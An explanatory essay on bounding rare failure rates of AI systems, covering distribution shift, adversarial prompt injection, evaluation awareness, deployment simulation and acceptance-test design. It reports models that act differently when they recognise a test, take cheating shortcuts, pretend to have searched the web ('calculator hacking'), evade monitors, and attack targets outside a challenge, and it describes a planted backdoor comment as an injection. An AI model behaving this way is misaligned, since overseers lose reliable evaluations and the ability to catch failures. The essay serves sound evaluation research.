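Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests in the coding assistant's test is to add a login to a program from the 1990s, and the assistant writes an insecure password check for 1% of them. If it never fails on anything else, its failure rate is one in a million. A software company then advises its customers to modernize their old programs with the assistant, and the share of such requests rises to 1 in 100. The assistant hasn't changed and still fails on 1% of them, but its failure rate is now one in 10,000.

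The test result remains correct for the requests that the developer tested, but it may not hold when real use differs from them. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research, Hilton gives such differences as the main reason to study failures that are too rare to sample. Even a small change in the instructions can have a large effect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. A test with only the stricter instructions would have understated the failure rate under the looser ones by a factor of 30.

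### Three bounds on the failure rate in use

As before, D(x) is the share of test requests that are x, q(x) is the probability that the answer to x fails, and p is the failure rate in the test. Write U(x) for the share of requests that are x in real use. The simplest bound uses the largest ratio between the two shares. If no request is more than M times as common in use as in testing, then

p_use = Σ U(x) · q(x) ≤ M · Σ D(x) · q(x) = M · p

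so the failure rate grows at most M times.

Another measure is the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of requests. At worst, the whole difference goes to requests that always fail:

p_use ≤ p + d

If d is 0.001, the failure rate can rise by one in 1,000. This swamps a tested rate of one in a million.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(U(x)/D(x)) over real requests, measured in nats. Grouping the requests and answers into failures and successes can't increase the divergence, which gives

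p_use · ln(p_use/p) + (1 − p_use) · ln[(1 − p_use)/(1 − p)] ≤ KL

If the tested failure rate p is one in a million, a divergence of 0.1 nats allows a failure rate in real use of up to 1.2%, which is 12,000 times the tested rate. This is possible even though a divergence of 0.1 nats means that real requests are, on (geometric) average, only about 10% more common in use than in testing.

In the example of the old programs, the failure rate in use is 100 per million. The three bounds compare with it as follows.

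| Measure | Value in the example | Highest failure rate it allows, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio M | 100 | 100 |
| Total variation d | 0.0099 | about 9,900 |
| KL divergence | 0.036 nats | about 4,800 |

The ratio bound is the only one that a longer test can lower much, because it is the only one proportional to the tested rate. If M is 10, the developer can support a claim of one failure in a million uses by testing to one in 10 million, which takes about 30 million failure-free trials. If the developer knows only that d is at most 0.001, no test is long enough to support that claim, because even a system that never fails in the test could fail once in 1,000 uses. With a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, supporting the claim would require a tested failure rate with more than 43,000 zeros after the decimal point.

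### What a developer can find out about real requests

For open-ended text, nobody can fully measure any of these quantities. M is a maximum over all possible requests, including those that no customer has sent. A single real request that the test could never have produced makes both M and the KL divergence infinite. The total variation distance stays finite but is hard to estimate from samples, because long prompts are nearly all unique and two samples would share almost none even if they came from the same distribution.

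The developer can train a classifier to guess whether a request came from the test or from real use. If the classifier is right with probability a on an even mix of the two, the distance d between the two distributions is at least 2a − 1. This method can prove that the distributions differ, but not that they are close, because a better classifier might find a difference that this one missed. Detecting a distance of one in a million would also take about a trillion requests.

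A log of real requests makes the problem easier. The developer's full claim covers the requests that customers sent for login code in September 2026, and a random sample from that month's log has the right distribution by construction. For October, the developer can sort both months' requests into kinds and compare their shares. Suppose that no familiar kind is more than three times as common in October, and that 0.1% of October's requests are of new kinds, perhaps because a new web framework has come out. Then

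p_use ≤ 3 · p + 0.001 · p_new

where p_new is the failure rate on the new kinds. Without further testing, p_new could be 100%, and the bound would be worse than one in 1,000. But about 3,000 failure-free trials on the new kinds would show that they fail less than once in 1,000 times, and they would then add at most one in a million. With the original claim for the familiar kinds, October's failure rate would be at most four in a million.

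This calculation assumes that the system fails on each familiar kind of request as often in October as in September. That may be wrong even if the topics stay the same, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude.

A restricted task allows a firmer bound. Suppose customers order a password check by filling in a form with 5 programming languages, 10 frameworks, 6 databases and 4 login methods. There are only 1,200 possible orders, and the developer can test each equally often. If no order makes up more than 5% of real use, M is at most 0.05 × 1,200, or 60. About 180 million failure-free trials would then support a claimed failure rate of one in a million for every mix of orders within that limit. At one cent per trial, the test would cost $1.8 million.

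### Users who search for failures

The failure rate is an average over the requests people send, but some people choose their requests to make the system fail. Wu and Hilton warn that rare inputs can become much more likely when an adversary picks them. Suppose a strange comment in a piece of code always makes the assistant leave a back door, and ordinary customers would paste such a comment once in a trillion requests. The comment adds almost nothing to the tested rate, and no realistic test would find it.

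An attacker might find the comment by trying many variations on his own account, and then hide it in a popular code template, so that every copy can cause a failure without another search. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will later read. If 1 in 10,000 requests includes the template, the failure rate is at least 100 per million. If the developer blocks the comment after a week, the average over the year is still about two per million.

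Tests that allow repeated attempts come closer to measuring this risk. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems with automated attacks, ran 1,810 selected prompt injections against OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, these figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt.

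Gray Swan has since published a comparison of many developers' models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even a 2.3% chance over 15 attacks corresponds to about 1,600 successes per million individual attempts. Gray Swan's attacks are designed to be hard to resist, so these figures don't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, but they are much more relevant to a customer whose agent reads untrusted web pages.

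The assumption that attempts are independent probably exaggerates how fast the risk grows. Under that assumption, at 0.6% per attempt, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly break Astra in any scenario. In practice, some scenarios are much harder to break than others, and the easy ones break first. In Angell and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% of harmful requests succeeded when the model gave a single greedy answer. If every request had succeeded at that rate, 300 answers per request would have been enough for 99% of the requests to succeed, but only 74% did even after 10,000.

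A simple model reproduces this slowdown. If the share of scenarios where an attacker's chance of success on each attempt is below a is proportional to a^b for small a, the share still unbroken after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−b). If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts would halve the unbroken share. But the model assumes that the attacker only repeats himself, whereas a real attacker learns from each refusal.

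OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test accounts for learning by letting attacking models adapt their strategy to Astra's answers. Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt within a fixed budget. A developer could make a separate claim in this form, such as that fewer than 1% of attackers of a stated kind succeed within 100 attempts. If about 300 independent attackers all failed, that would support the claim at 95% confidence. The claim wouldn't hold for a stronger attacker, and it couldn't replace the failure rate. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that the results of adversarial audits like these depend on the auditors' access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports. Adding an assumed share of attackers to the input distribution, as Wang and colleagues do in SCARCE, connects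 the attackers' success rate to the failure rate only for the kinds of attack that the tester has measured.

### Models that recognize a test

A test can't reveal a failure whose trigger never occurs in it, however many trials it includes. Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Changing the dates in the newspaper articles the model reads may not convince it, because a capable model could notice that other details don't fit. Hilton suggests randomizing details such as the president's name, so that at least a few versions are convincing, and then estimating the low probability of failure from the model's internals. He concedes that the tester still has to think of plausible situations.

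The trigger could also be any sign that the model is in real use. Suppose that a model recognizes a share a of the trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those, and that it never mistakes real use for a test. If recognition has nothing to do with how dangerous the input is, the true failure rate is

p_use = p / (1 − a)

If the model recognizes 50% of the tests (a = 50%), the developer needs six million failure-free trials instead of three million, and at 99% the number rises to 300 million. If the model recognizes exactly those tests in which it would otherwise fail, the measured failure rate is zero and no correction works.

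Models used to mention being tested only rarely. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), OpenAI's o3 did so in 2.3% of runs before training against covert behavior and 4.5% after. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, and the researchers think greater awareness of being tested probably caused part of the drop. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about these experiments, describes such mentions rising from 2% to 20.6% during one training run on a larger model.

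Several groups have measured higher rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in tests and in real conversations (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). Souly, Kirk and colleagues at AISI had Anthropic's models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). Hsu and Arnesen studied six models for OpenAI (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026), and Infobae reports their figures (*OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own results for Claude Mythos 5.2.

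| Model | Sign of awareness | In tests | In real use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% | Williams and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reasoning or answer mentions a possible test | 36.3% | no figure | Souly and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (preview) | Reasoning or answer mentions a possible test | 17.1% | no figure | Souly and colleagues |
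| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Reasoning mentions a test | 50.6% | no figure | Apollo Research, in OpenAI's system card |
| Six OpenAI models | Reasoning mentions a test | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% | Hsu and Arnesen, via Infobae |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal activations link the idea of a test to a choice | 43% | no figure | Anthropic, via cheema |

The rows can't be used to rank the models because they use different tests and definitions. Within one developer's measurements, newer models mostly score higher. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 is higher than for three slightly older models, which scored 32% to 36%. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found the ability in two Chinese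 models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting how often it writes that it is being tested probably underestimates how often it recognizes a test. Souly and colleagues found no such remarks from GPT-5, but they couldn't see its reasoning. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly whether transcripts came from tests, it answered yes for at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests and for 5.4% of those from real conversations.

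### Does awareness make the results look better or worse?

A test can overstate or understate how often a model fails in real use. Hsu and Arnesen gave six models tasks in which they ran into a warning or restriction, and compared their behavior with behavior in similar situations in logs of real coding work. All six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae. The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. Models that correctly inferred that it concerned warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. The second group may have taken the warning itself for an attack.

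Hsu and Arnesen also tested this experimentally. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong purpose shifted their success rates substantially in opposite directions. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with real use, where the situations were only roughly matched.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a shift in the more worrying direction. In a task that tempts a model to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The test covered a single environment and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They don't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's experiment,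 since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

A developer therefore can't treat test results as a worst case or correct them by a standard factor, but must measure the effect for each model. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting it. Anthropic's 43% figure counts transcripts in which the idea of a test influenced a choice, but the company says little about whether those choices were better or worse than in real use. Apollo Research didn't consider the low rates of misbehavior in its own tests of Astra substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, given the model's high awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

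### Tests built from real traffic

The most direct remedy for both problems is to test a new model on conversations that customers have already had. Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
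3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehavior, and measure how often each known kind occurs.
4. After the release, measure real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

Researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the simulation's forecasts before looking at the real rates. Most forecasts for the three newest models were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Among kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. For prohibited content, where OpenAI also has a conventional test built from difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the conventional test 54%.

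For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming that the old model's rates would continue. It was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of behavior, although it did better when rates changed a lot. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

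Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to technical differences between the simulation and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the change in conversations caused limited error. To allow for a factor of 2.5, the coding assistant's developer would need about 7.5 million failure-free trials instead of three million. A factor of 21 would require 63 million. But future errors could be larger than past ones, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do, such as the ability to use a new tool.

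Deployment simulation also can't reliably find failures too rare for its sample. The researchers expected to detect new kinds of misbehavior only at rates above about 30 cases per million conversations. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They propose making failures more common in the sample and correcting the estimate afterwards, as in importance sampling.

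On all three of their measures of evaluation awareness, simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, and gave it access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and records of past tool responses. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Without the extra material, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

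When OpenAI applied this method to GPT-6 Astra, the simulated run won only 42.6% of the comparisons. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of the 54,218 tasks with Astra (about 630 per million) and in 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains Astra's better result, although the check would miss a model that recognized the test without mentioning it.

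Souly and colleagues distinguished two ways a model can recognize a test, by its setting and by its task. They ran their tests in a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On everyday coding tasks, most models couldn't tell its transcripts from logs of AISI's real use, and the best model was right in only 62% of pairs. But the models could still recognize the tests of research sabotage, mainly because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues argue that recognition by task is less of a problem if equally sensitive tasks occur in real use, because the model would suspect a test there too.

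Test environments also have to become more realistic with each new model. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that a simulation is not real, even if it was built from real conversations.

### Gradual release

After release, the developer can count failures on real requests instead of imitating them. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a changed version at first, watching it for 24 to 48 hours, and returning to the old version if the results get worse. Under the earlier assumptions, ChatGPT's users send about 110,000 requests for a password check each day. A tenth of those over two days is 22,000 requests, and if none fails, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about one in 7,300.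 Collecting three million requests at this pace would take about nine months.

Gradual release is therefore better at catching large errors than at confirming very low rates. If the assistant's failure rate in use were really one in 10,000, as in the example of the old programs, the developer would have about an 89% chance of seeing at least one failure in those two days, assuming the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only a share s of failures and the developer withdraws the version as soon as it catches one, users suffer 1/s failures on average, whatever the failure rate. For a judge that catches half of them, that is two failures. This may be acceptable for insecure password checks, but it isn't for failures that could kill people.

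The judge may also get worse as models improve. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, but it found that misbehavior is visible in Astra's reasoning less often than in Sol's, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when told to. A model that behaves well for the first two days and waits for a later trigger would also pass.

### Claims limited to what the test covered

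*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) orders tests of agents that run computer systems in five steps: fixed data, replays of real incidents, trials in an isolated copy, observation of live incidents without the power to act, and narrow, reversible actions in the live system. It recommends that developers claim no more than the highest step they have tested supports. Under this rule, a developer who has only replayed September's requests can make claims about those requests, but not about an agent that edits customers' code without supervision.

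Developers can also restrict use to match the test, much as Waymo's cars drive only in certain cities. The coding assistant could accept requests only for certain programming languages and refuse the rest. This would remove many unfamiliar requests, but because requests are free text, those it accepts could still contain unusual wordings or hidden comments. The refusals would also count toward the separate limit on refusals, so the developer couldn't make the claim easier to meet by turning most customers away.

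The order form with 1,200 combinations goes further. If all 1,200 are equally common in the test, no real mix can make any of them more than 1,200 times as common, so 3.6 billion failure-free trials would support a failure rate of one in a million for every possible mix. This bound would hold even if an attacker always chose the worst combination. Test orders would look exactly like real ones, so the model couldn't use the order to recognize a test. The developer would also have to keep the date and everything else in the model's instructions within a tested range. At one cent per trial, the test would cost $36 million, and the form would prevent the customer with a program from the 1990s from pasting in his code.

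## What rules must a test have before payment can depend on it?

A funder can pay for a system that rarely fails, or for a method that estimates failure rates accurately. A coding assistant that writes one insecure password check in 10 million is worth buying even if nobody can measure that rate precisely. An accurate estimation method is also valuable, even if it shows that every assistant on sale is unsafe. To pay for a system, the funder needs an acceptance test with fixed rules, whose result decides whether the seller is paid, while paying for a method requires a way to score its estimates against known rates.

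### The buyer's risk and the seller's risk

An assistant that fails once in a million requests has a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. This chance of accepting a bad system is the buyer's risk. The seller's risk is the chance that a good system fails the test, which is large under the zero-failure rule. The table shows how often a system passes that test and two longer ones with the same buyer's risk.

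| True failure rate | No failures in 3.0 million trials | At most one in 4.7 million | At most two in 6.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a million | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| 1 in a million | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2 million | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| 1 in 10 million | 74% | 92% | 97% |

An assistant ten times better than the contract requires still fails the shortest test 26% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, the seller needs an assistant with a failure rate of about one in 28 million. A longer test that allows one or two failures is fairer to the seller. But SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter on testing equipment, points out that it would take an infinitely long test to remove both the risk of failing a good assistant and the risk of passing a bad one.

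American voting machines must now pass a test of this kind by reading at least 10 million ballot positions (places where a voter can make a mark) without error, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *EAC Decision on Request for Interpretation 2023-02 Minimum Ballot Positions* (2023). An earlier standard set a target of at most one error per 10 million positions. A machine with exactly that error rate would fail the new test 63% of the time.

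The new rule is also less strict for individual devices than it appears, because the testing laboratory may divide the 10 million positions among all the devices in a system. If a scanner reads two million of them without error, the test shows only that the scanner's error rate is below about one in 670,000.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

In a sequential test, the tester checks after every trial whether the evidence is already strong enough to decide. Suppose the buyer wants to reject systems that fail once in a million trials and accept those that fail once in 10 million. After n trials with k failures, the results are

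E = exp(9 × 10⁻⁷ · n) / 10^k

times as probable at the good rate as at the bad one. Each success raises E slightly, and each failure divides it by ten. The buyer accepts the system if E reaches 20 and rejects it if E falls to 1/20.

For a system with the bad rate, the expected value of E stays at 1 throughout the test. Ville's inequality then implies that E has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The same argument in reverse limits the seller's risk to 5%.

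| Failures so far | Accept after this many trials | Reject if the latest failure came before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 million | never |
| 1 | 5.9 million | never |
| 2 | 8.4 million | 1.8 million |
| 3 | 11.0 million | 4.3 million |

A system with no failures now passes after 3.3 million trials instead of three million, because a system that fails once can still pass. On average, the test takes about 4.2 million trials for a system at the good rate and 2.5 million for one at the bad rate. The fixed test with similar risks allows two failures in 6.3 million trials. It can end at the third failure, so a bad system takes about 2.9 million trials on average, and the sequential test saves more trials on good systems. *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 2* likewise describes a smaller average sample as the general advantage of sequential tests. Systems with rates between the two can take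 much longer, so the contract needs a maximum number of trials, after which the buyer rejects the system.

The earlier voting-machine standard used a sequential test with a target error rate of one in 10 million positions and a maximum of one in 500,000. The test required 1,549,703 positions without error for each processing function, which is exactly the number the formula gives if both risks are 5%. A perfect record of that length supports only the claim that the error rate is below about one in 517,000, nearly 20 times the target. The advocacy group VotersUnite argues that the test gives false assurance that machines meet the accuracy required by federal law, and the arithmetic supports this criticism with respect to the target.

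The sequential test also left laboratories unsure what to do if a machine passed the accuracy test and then made errors in another part of the testing, according to a discussion draft from NIST, the US standards institute. A contract for the coding assistant should therefore state which trials count. It should also include the formula behind its table of limits. Yen (2005), in *Error Rate Qualification Testing*, reported concerns that an official table for a related test of voting equipment matched neither the standard formulas nor its own 1990 edition, although the stated assumptions hadn't changed.

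### A hundred entrants

A 5% buyer's risk applies to one system tested once. A prize may attract many entrants, and some bad ones will be lucky. A system that fails twice in a million trials has only a 0.25% chance of passing the zero-failure test. Among 100 such systems, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0025)^100 ≈ 22%

If 100 bad entrants each fail once in a million trials, at least one will almost certainly pass, and five will pass on average. If one good entrant that fails once in 10 million trials also takes the test, it has a 74% chance of passing. On average, about 87% of the systems that pass will be bad.

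The funder can require every system that passes to repeat the test on fresh, private inputs. The chance that any of the 100 entrants with a failure rate of two in a million passes both rounds is about 0.06%. The second round adds little testing because few systems reach it, but it lowers the good entrant's chance of passing to 55%.

A stricter confidence level protects the funder in one round. To keep the total risk below 5% for 100 bad entrants, each can have at most a 0.05% chance of passing, which requires 7.6 million trials without a failure. The good entrant would pass this test only 47% of the time, so the funder should combine the stricter level with a sequential test, which lets a good system pass even after a failure.

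Limiting the number of entries also helps if the limit covers near copies. A seller who retrains his assistant slightly and submits it 100 times has as many chances to pass as 100 separate sellers.

### When a bad system is worth entering

Whether developers submit systems they know are bad depends on how much the test costs and how much passing is worth. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, consider a drug company that can pay $10 million for a trial in which an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) criticizes ordinary tests in general because they don't discourage people who know their product is bad.

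Suppose the prize for the coding assistant is $10 million and it costs $30,000 to enter. A seller whose assistant fails once in a million requests has a 5% chance of winning, which is worth $500,000. To make entry unprofitable, the funder must reduce that chance to $30,000/$10 million, or 0.3%, which takes 5.8 million failure-free trials. This approach ties the strictness of the test to its cost and the value of approval. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) traces it to Tetenov (2016).

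Alternatively, the funder could keep the three million trials and charge an entry fee of $500,000, which he should collect in advance. If the seller instead pays one cent per trial and the test ends at the first failure, entering an assistant with a failure rate of one in a million costs him only about $9,500 on average.

The payment can also grow with the evidence. An e-value is a number computed from the results whose average is at most 1 for any bad system. Bates and colleagues show that entry is unprofitable for every bad system exactly when the payment is the entry cost multiplied by an e-value. The ratio E in the sequential test is an e-value, so a seller who pays $30,000 to enter could receive $30,000 times E. That is $600,000 after 3.3 million failure-free trials and $10 million after about 6.5 million.

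Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend this result to sellers who choose when to stop. They also allow payments in stages that the buyer can't take back. If the seller receives r_j when E first reaches the level a_j, a bad system can't profit on average as long as

Σ r_j / a_j ≤ entry cost

If entry costs $30,000, the buyer could pay $300,000 when E reaches 20 and another $15 million when it reaches 1,000. Each stage uses $15,000 of the limit. Reaching the second stage would take about 7.7 million failure-free trials.

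These calculations cover only the money in the contract. A company that could advertise its assistant as certified to fail less than once in a million requests might gain far more than the prize, and would then enter even if it expected to lose the entry fee.

### Rules against cheating

The calculations so far assume an honest test. Each of the following rules prevents a particular way around it.

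| Rule | Abuse that it prevents |
|---|---|
| The seller submits one fixed version, and the auditor records a digital fingerprint of its files | The seller tests a careful model and delivers a cheaper one |
| The auditor draws the inputs after the submission | The seller trains the system on the test |
| The contract fixes the stopping rule and the number of failures allowed | The seller prolongs an unlucky test until it looks better |
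| Every entry counts toward a limit, including failed ones | The seller submits near copies until one passes |
| The judge earns the same whatever the result | The judge overlooks failures for the seller or invents them for the buyer |
| The system must also do enough useful work | A system that refuses every request wins |
| The auditor resets the system before each trial and blocks outside connections | The system passes information between trials, or a person answers for it |
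| The auditor keeps a record of every trial, including crashes | Someone discards the trials that went badly |

The seller's fixed version must stay unchanged after delivery. If the assistant runs on the seller's computers, the buyer can't check this by comparing files and has to keep testing the answers. Chugg and colleagues cite work by Velasevic and colleagues on contracts that protect users of AI services from a provider who secretly downgrades the model.

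The funder also has to decide whether to publish the input generator, the program that draws the test requests. Publishing it shows sellers exactly what they are promising, but also lets them practice on as many requests as they like. This practice is harmless if the generator's requests are as varied as the customers'. But if every request names the database table "users", sellers may produce assistants that are safe only with that name. Keeping the generator secret prevents such practice, but then sellers can't check that the test matches the contract, and a leak would give an advantage to whoever received it.

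A compromise is to publish the program but keep secret its random seed, the number that determines which requests it draws. Before the submission, the buyer and the seller each choose a number and deposit a fingerprint of it. The auditor combines the two numbers into the seed afterward, so neither side can pick a test that favors it. If the inputs are real requests, the auditor can use those that customers send after the submission.

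Measuring usefulness takes relatively few requests because success is common. With 10,000 requests, the auditor can measure a 95% success rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. The auditor should draw these requests from the same trials that test for failures. Otherwise, the seller could build an assistant that helps with typical usefulness questions but refuses anything that looks like a safety test.

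Deleting just a few trials from the record can change the result. If someone can discard three trials as technical errors after seeing the answers, an assistant with a failure rate of one in a million will usually pass. The auditor should therefore decide whether each trial is valid before anyone reads the answer, and set a separate limit on crashes.

He should also look for weaknesses that the seller doesn't know about. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that his software didn't depend on GPS signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

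### May the seller choose the proposal?

Importance sampling would make the test much shorter, but a dishonest seller could choose a proposal that almost never produces the failures he knows about, and the estimate would usually come out near zero. Even an honest seller can choose such a proposal by accident. Yang and colleagues warn that training a proposal to produce more failures can concentrate it on a few that are easy to find.

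If the contract allows the seller to propose one anyway, the auditor has at least four things to check:

1. The seller fixes the proposal before the auditor draws the scored sample, so that he can't pick the best of several runs.
2. The auditor recomputes the weights from the submitted model, because an error in the probabilities changes the estimate directly.
3. A stated share of the sample comes from the original distribution, to limit the weights.
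4. Independent testers search for failures by other means, and the auditor calculates how likely the proposal was to produce each one.

The fourth check can expose a bad proposal. Suppose the testers find an insecure answer whose weight would be 10,000 times the largest weight in the seller's sample. The proposal then almost never produces that answer, and probably misses others like it. But if the testers find nothing, both they and the proposal may still have missed the same kind of failure.

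A buyer can use importance sampling to reject a system, but shouldn't accept one based on a proposal distribution that the seller chose. The auditor could first run the test with his own proposal distribution and disqualify any system whose estimated failure rate is at least 20 times the limit. A system that meets the limit would have at most a 5% chance of being wrongly rejected, and only the remaining systems would need three million ordinary trials.

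### Paying for a method

A funder who wants better estimation methods can test them on events whose rates he already knows from very large samples. Contestants submit programs, and the organizers run each one with the same limited amount of computation and score it with a loss function that measures how far its estimates are from the known rates. The program with the lowest average loss wins.

The known rates must be precise enough to separate the contestants. With the 4.3 billion runs that Wu and Hilton used for each input distribution, the relative standard error is about 5% for a rate of one in 10 million and 15% for one in 100 million. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest occurrences, their splitting method no longer consistently beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition under a symmetric loss. The choice of events can change the winner, so the organizers should settle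 it before anyone enters.

They must also choose the loss. Squared error hardly notices mistakes about rare events. Doubling a rate of one in 100,000 costs 100 million times as much as reporting zero for a rate of one in a billion. Two common alternatives measure relative errors, but both become infinite when the estimate is zero. One is the squared difference between the logarithms. The other is the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true rate p and an estimate p̂ is

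p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

A search method that finds no failure reports zero, so a single unlucky event would give it an infinite average loss.

Parulekar and Liu's Shifted-Power Bregman loss keeps this penalty finite:

B(p, p̂) = ∫ (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The integral runs from the true rate to the estimate and adds up each value's distance from the true rate. The factor (t + ε)^(−α) gives more weight to values near zero, and the small number ε keeps the factor finite at zero. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula reduces to the Itakura–Saito loss.

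The exponent α sets the penalty for underestimation. The table compares estimates ten times too low with estimates ten times too high, ignoring the small effect of ε.

| α | Penalty for a tenfold underestimate relative to a tenfold overestimate | Use that Parulekar and Liu suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | equal | Neutral comparison of methods |
| 2 | 4.8 times | Oversight of product safety |
| 3 | 100 times | Audits for catastrophic risk |

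Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by p^(α − 2 − γ) to compare events of different rarity. With γ = 0, the same relative error gives about the same weighted loss at every rate, and a higher γ gives rarer events more weight.

A loss should also be a proper scoring rule, which means that a contestant minimizes his expected loss by reporting his true estimate of the probability. Suppose he thinks a rate is equally likely to be one in 10 million or one in 100,000, so that his average is about five in a million. Under B he does best by reporting that average, but under squared logarithmic error he does best by reporting one in a million, which is five times too low.

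The weights partly undo this advantage. Parulekar and Liu argue that the weights create no incentive to misreport because they don't depend on the estimate. This is correct for a contestant who knows the true rate. But the weights depend on the true rate, and with α = 1.5 and γ = 0, the uncertain contestant again does best by reporting one in a million. The weight is always 1 if α equals 2 + γ, so an organizer who wants honest averages could choose α = 2 and γ = 0.

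The penalty for reporting zero then depends on ε. With α = 2 and Parulekar and Liu's value of ε, reporting zero for a rate of one in a billion carries a penalty of about 3,000, compared with 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate. A contestant whose method finds nothing will therefore replace the zero with a guess. If he knows all the rates lie between one in a billion and one in 100,000, a guess in the middle may do fairly well. The organizers should include events outside that range and require the winner to beat the best constant guess by a wide margin.

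Repeated runs also matter, because a method that is usually accurate can occasionally be far off. Yang and colleagues use the quantile log error, which is the number of factors of ten within which 95% of repeated estimates fall of the true value. It is more stable than an average, which a few huge errors can dominate, but it ignores the worst 5% of runs, which may worry a buyer most.

### Known events and unknown ones

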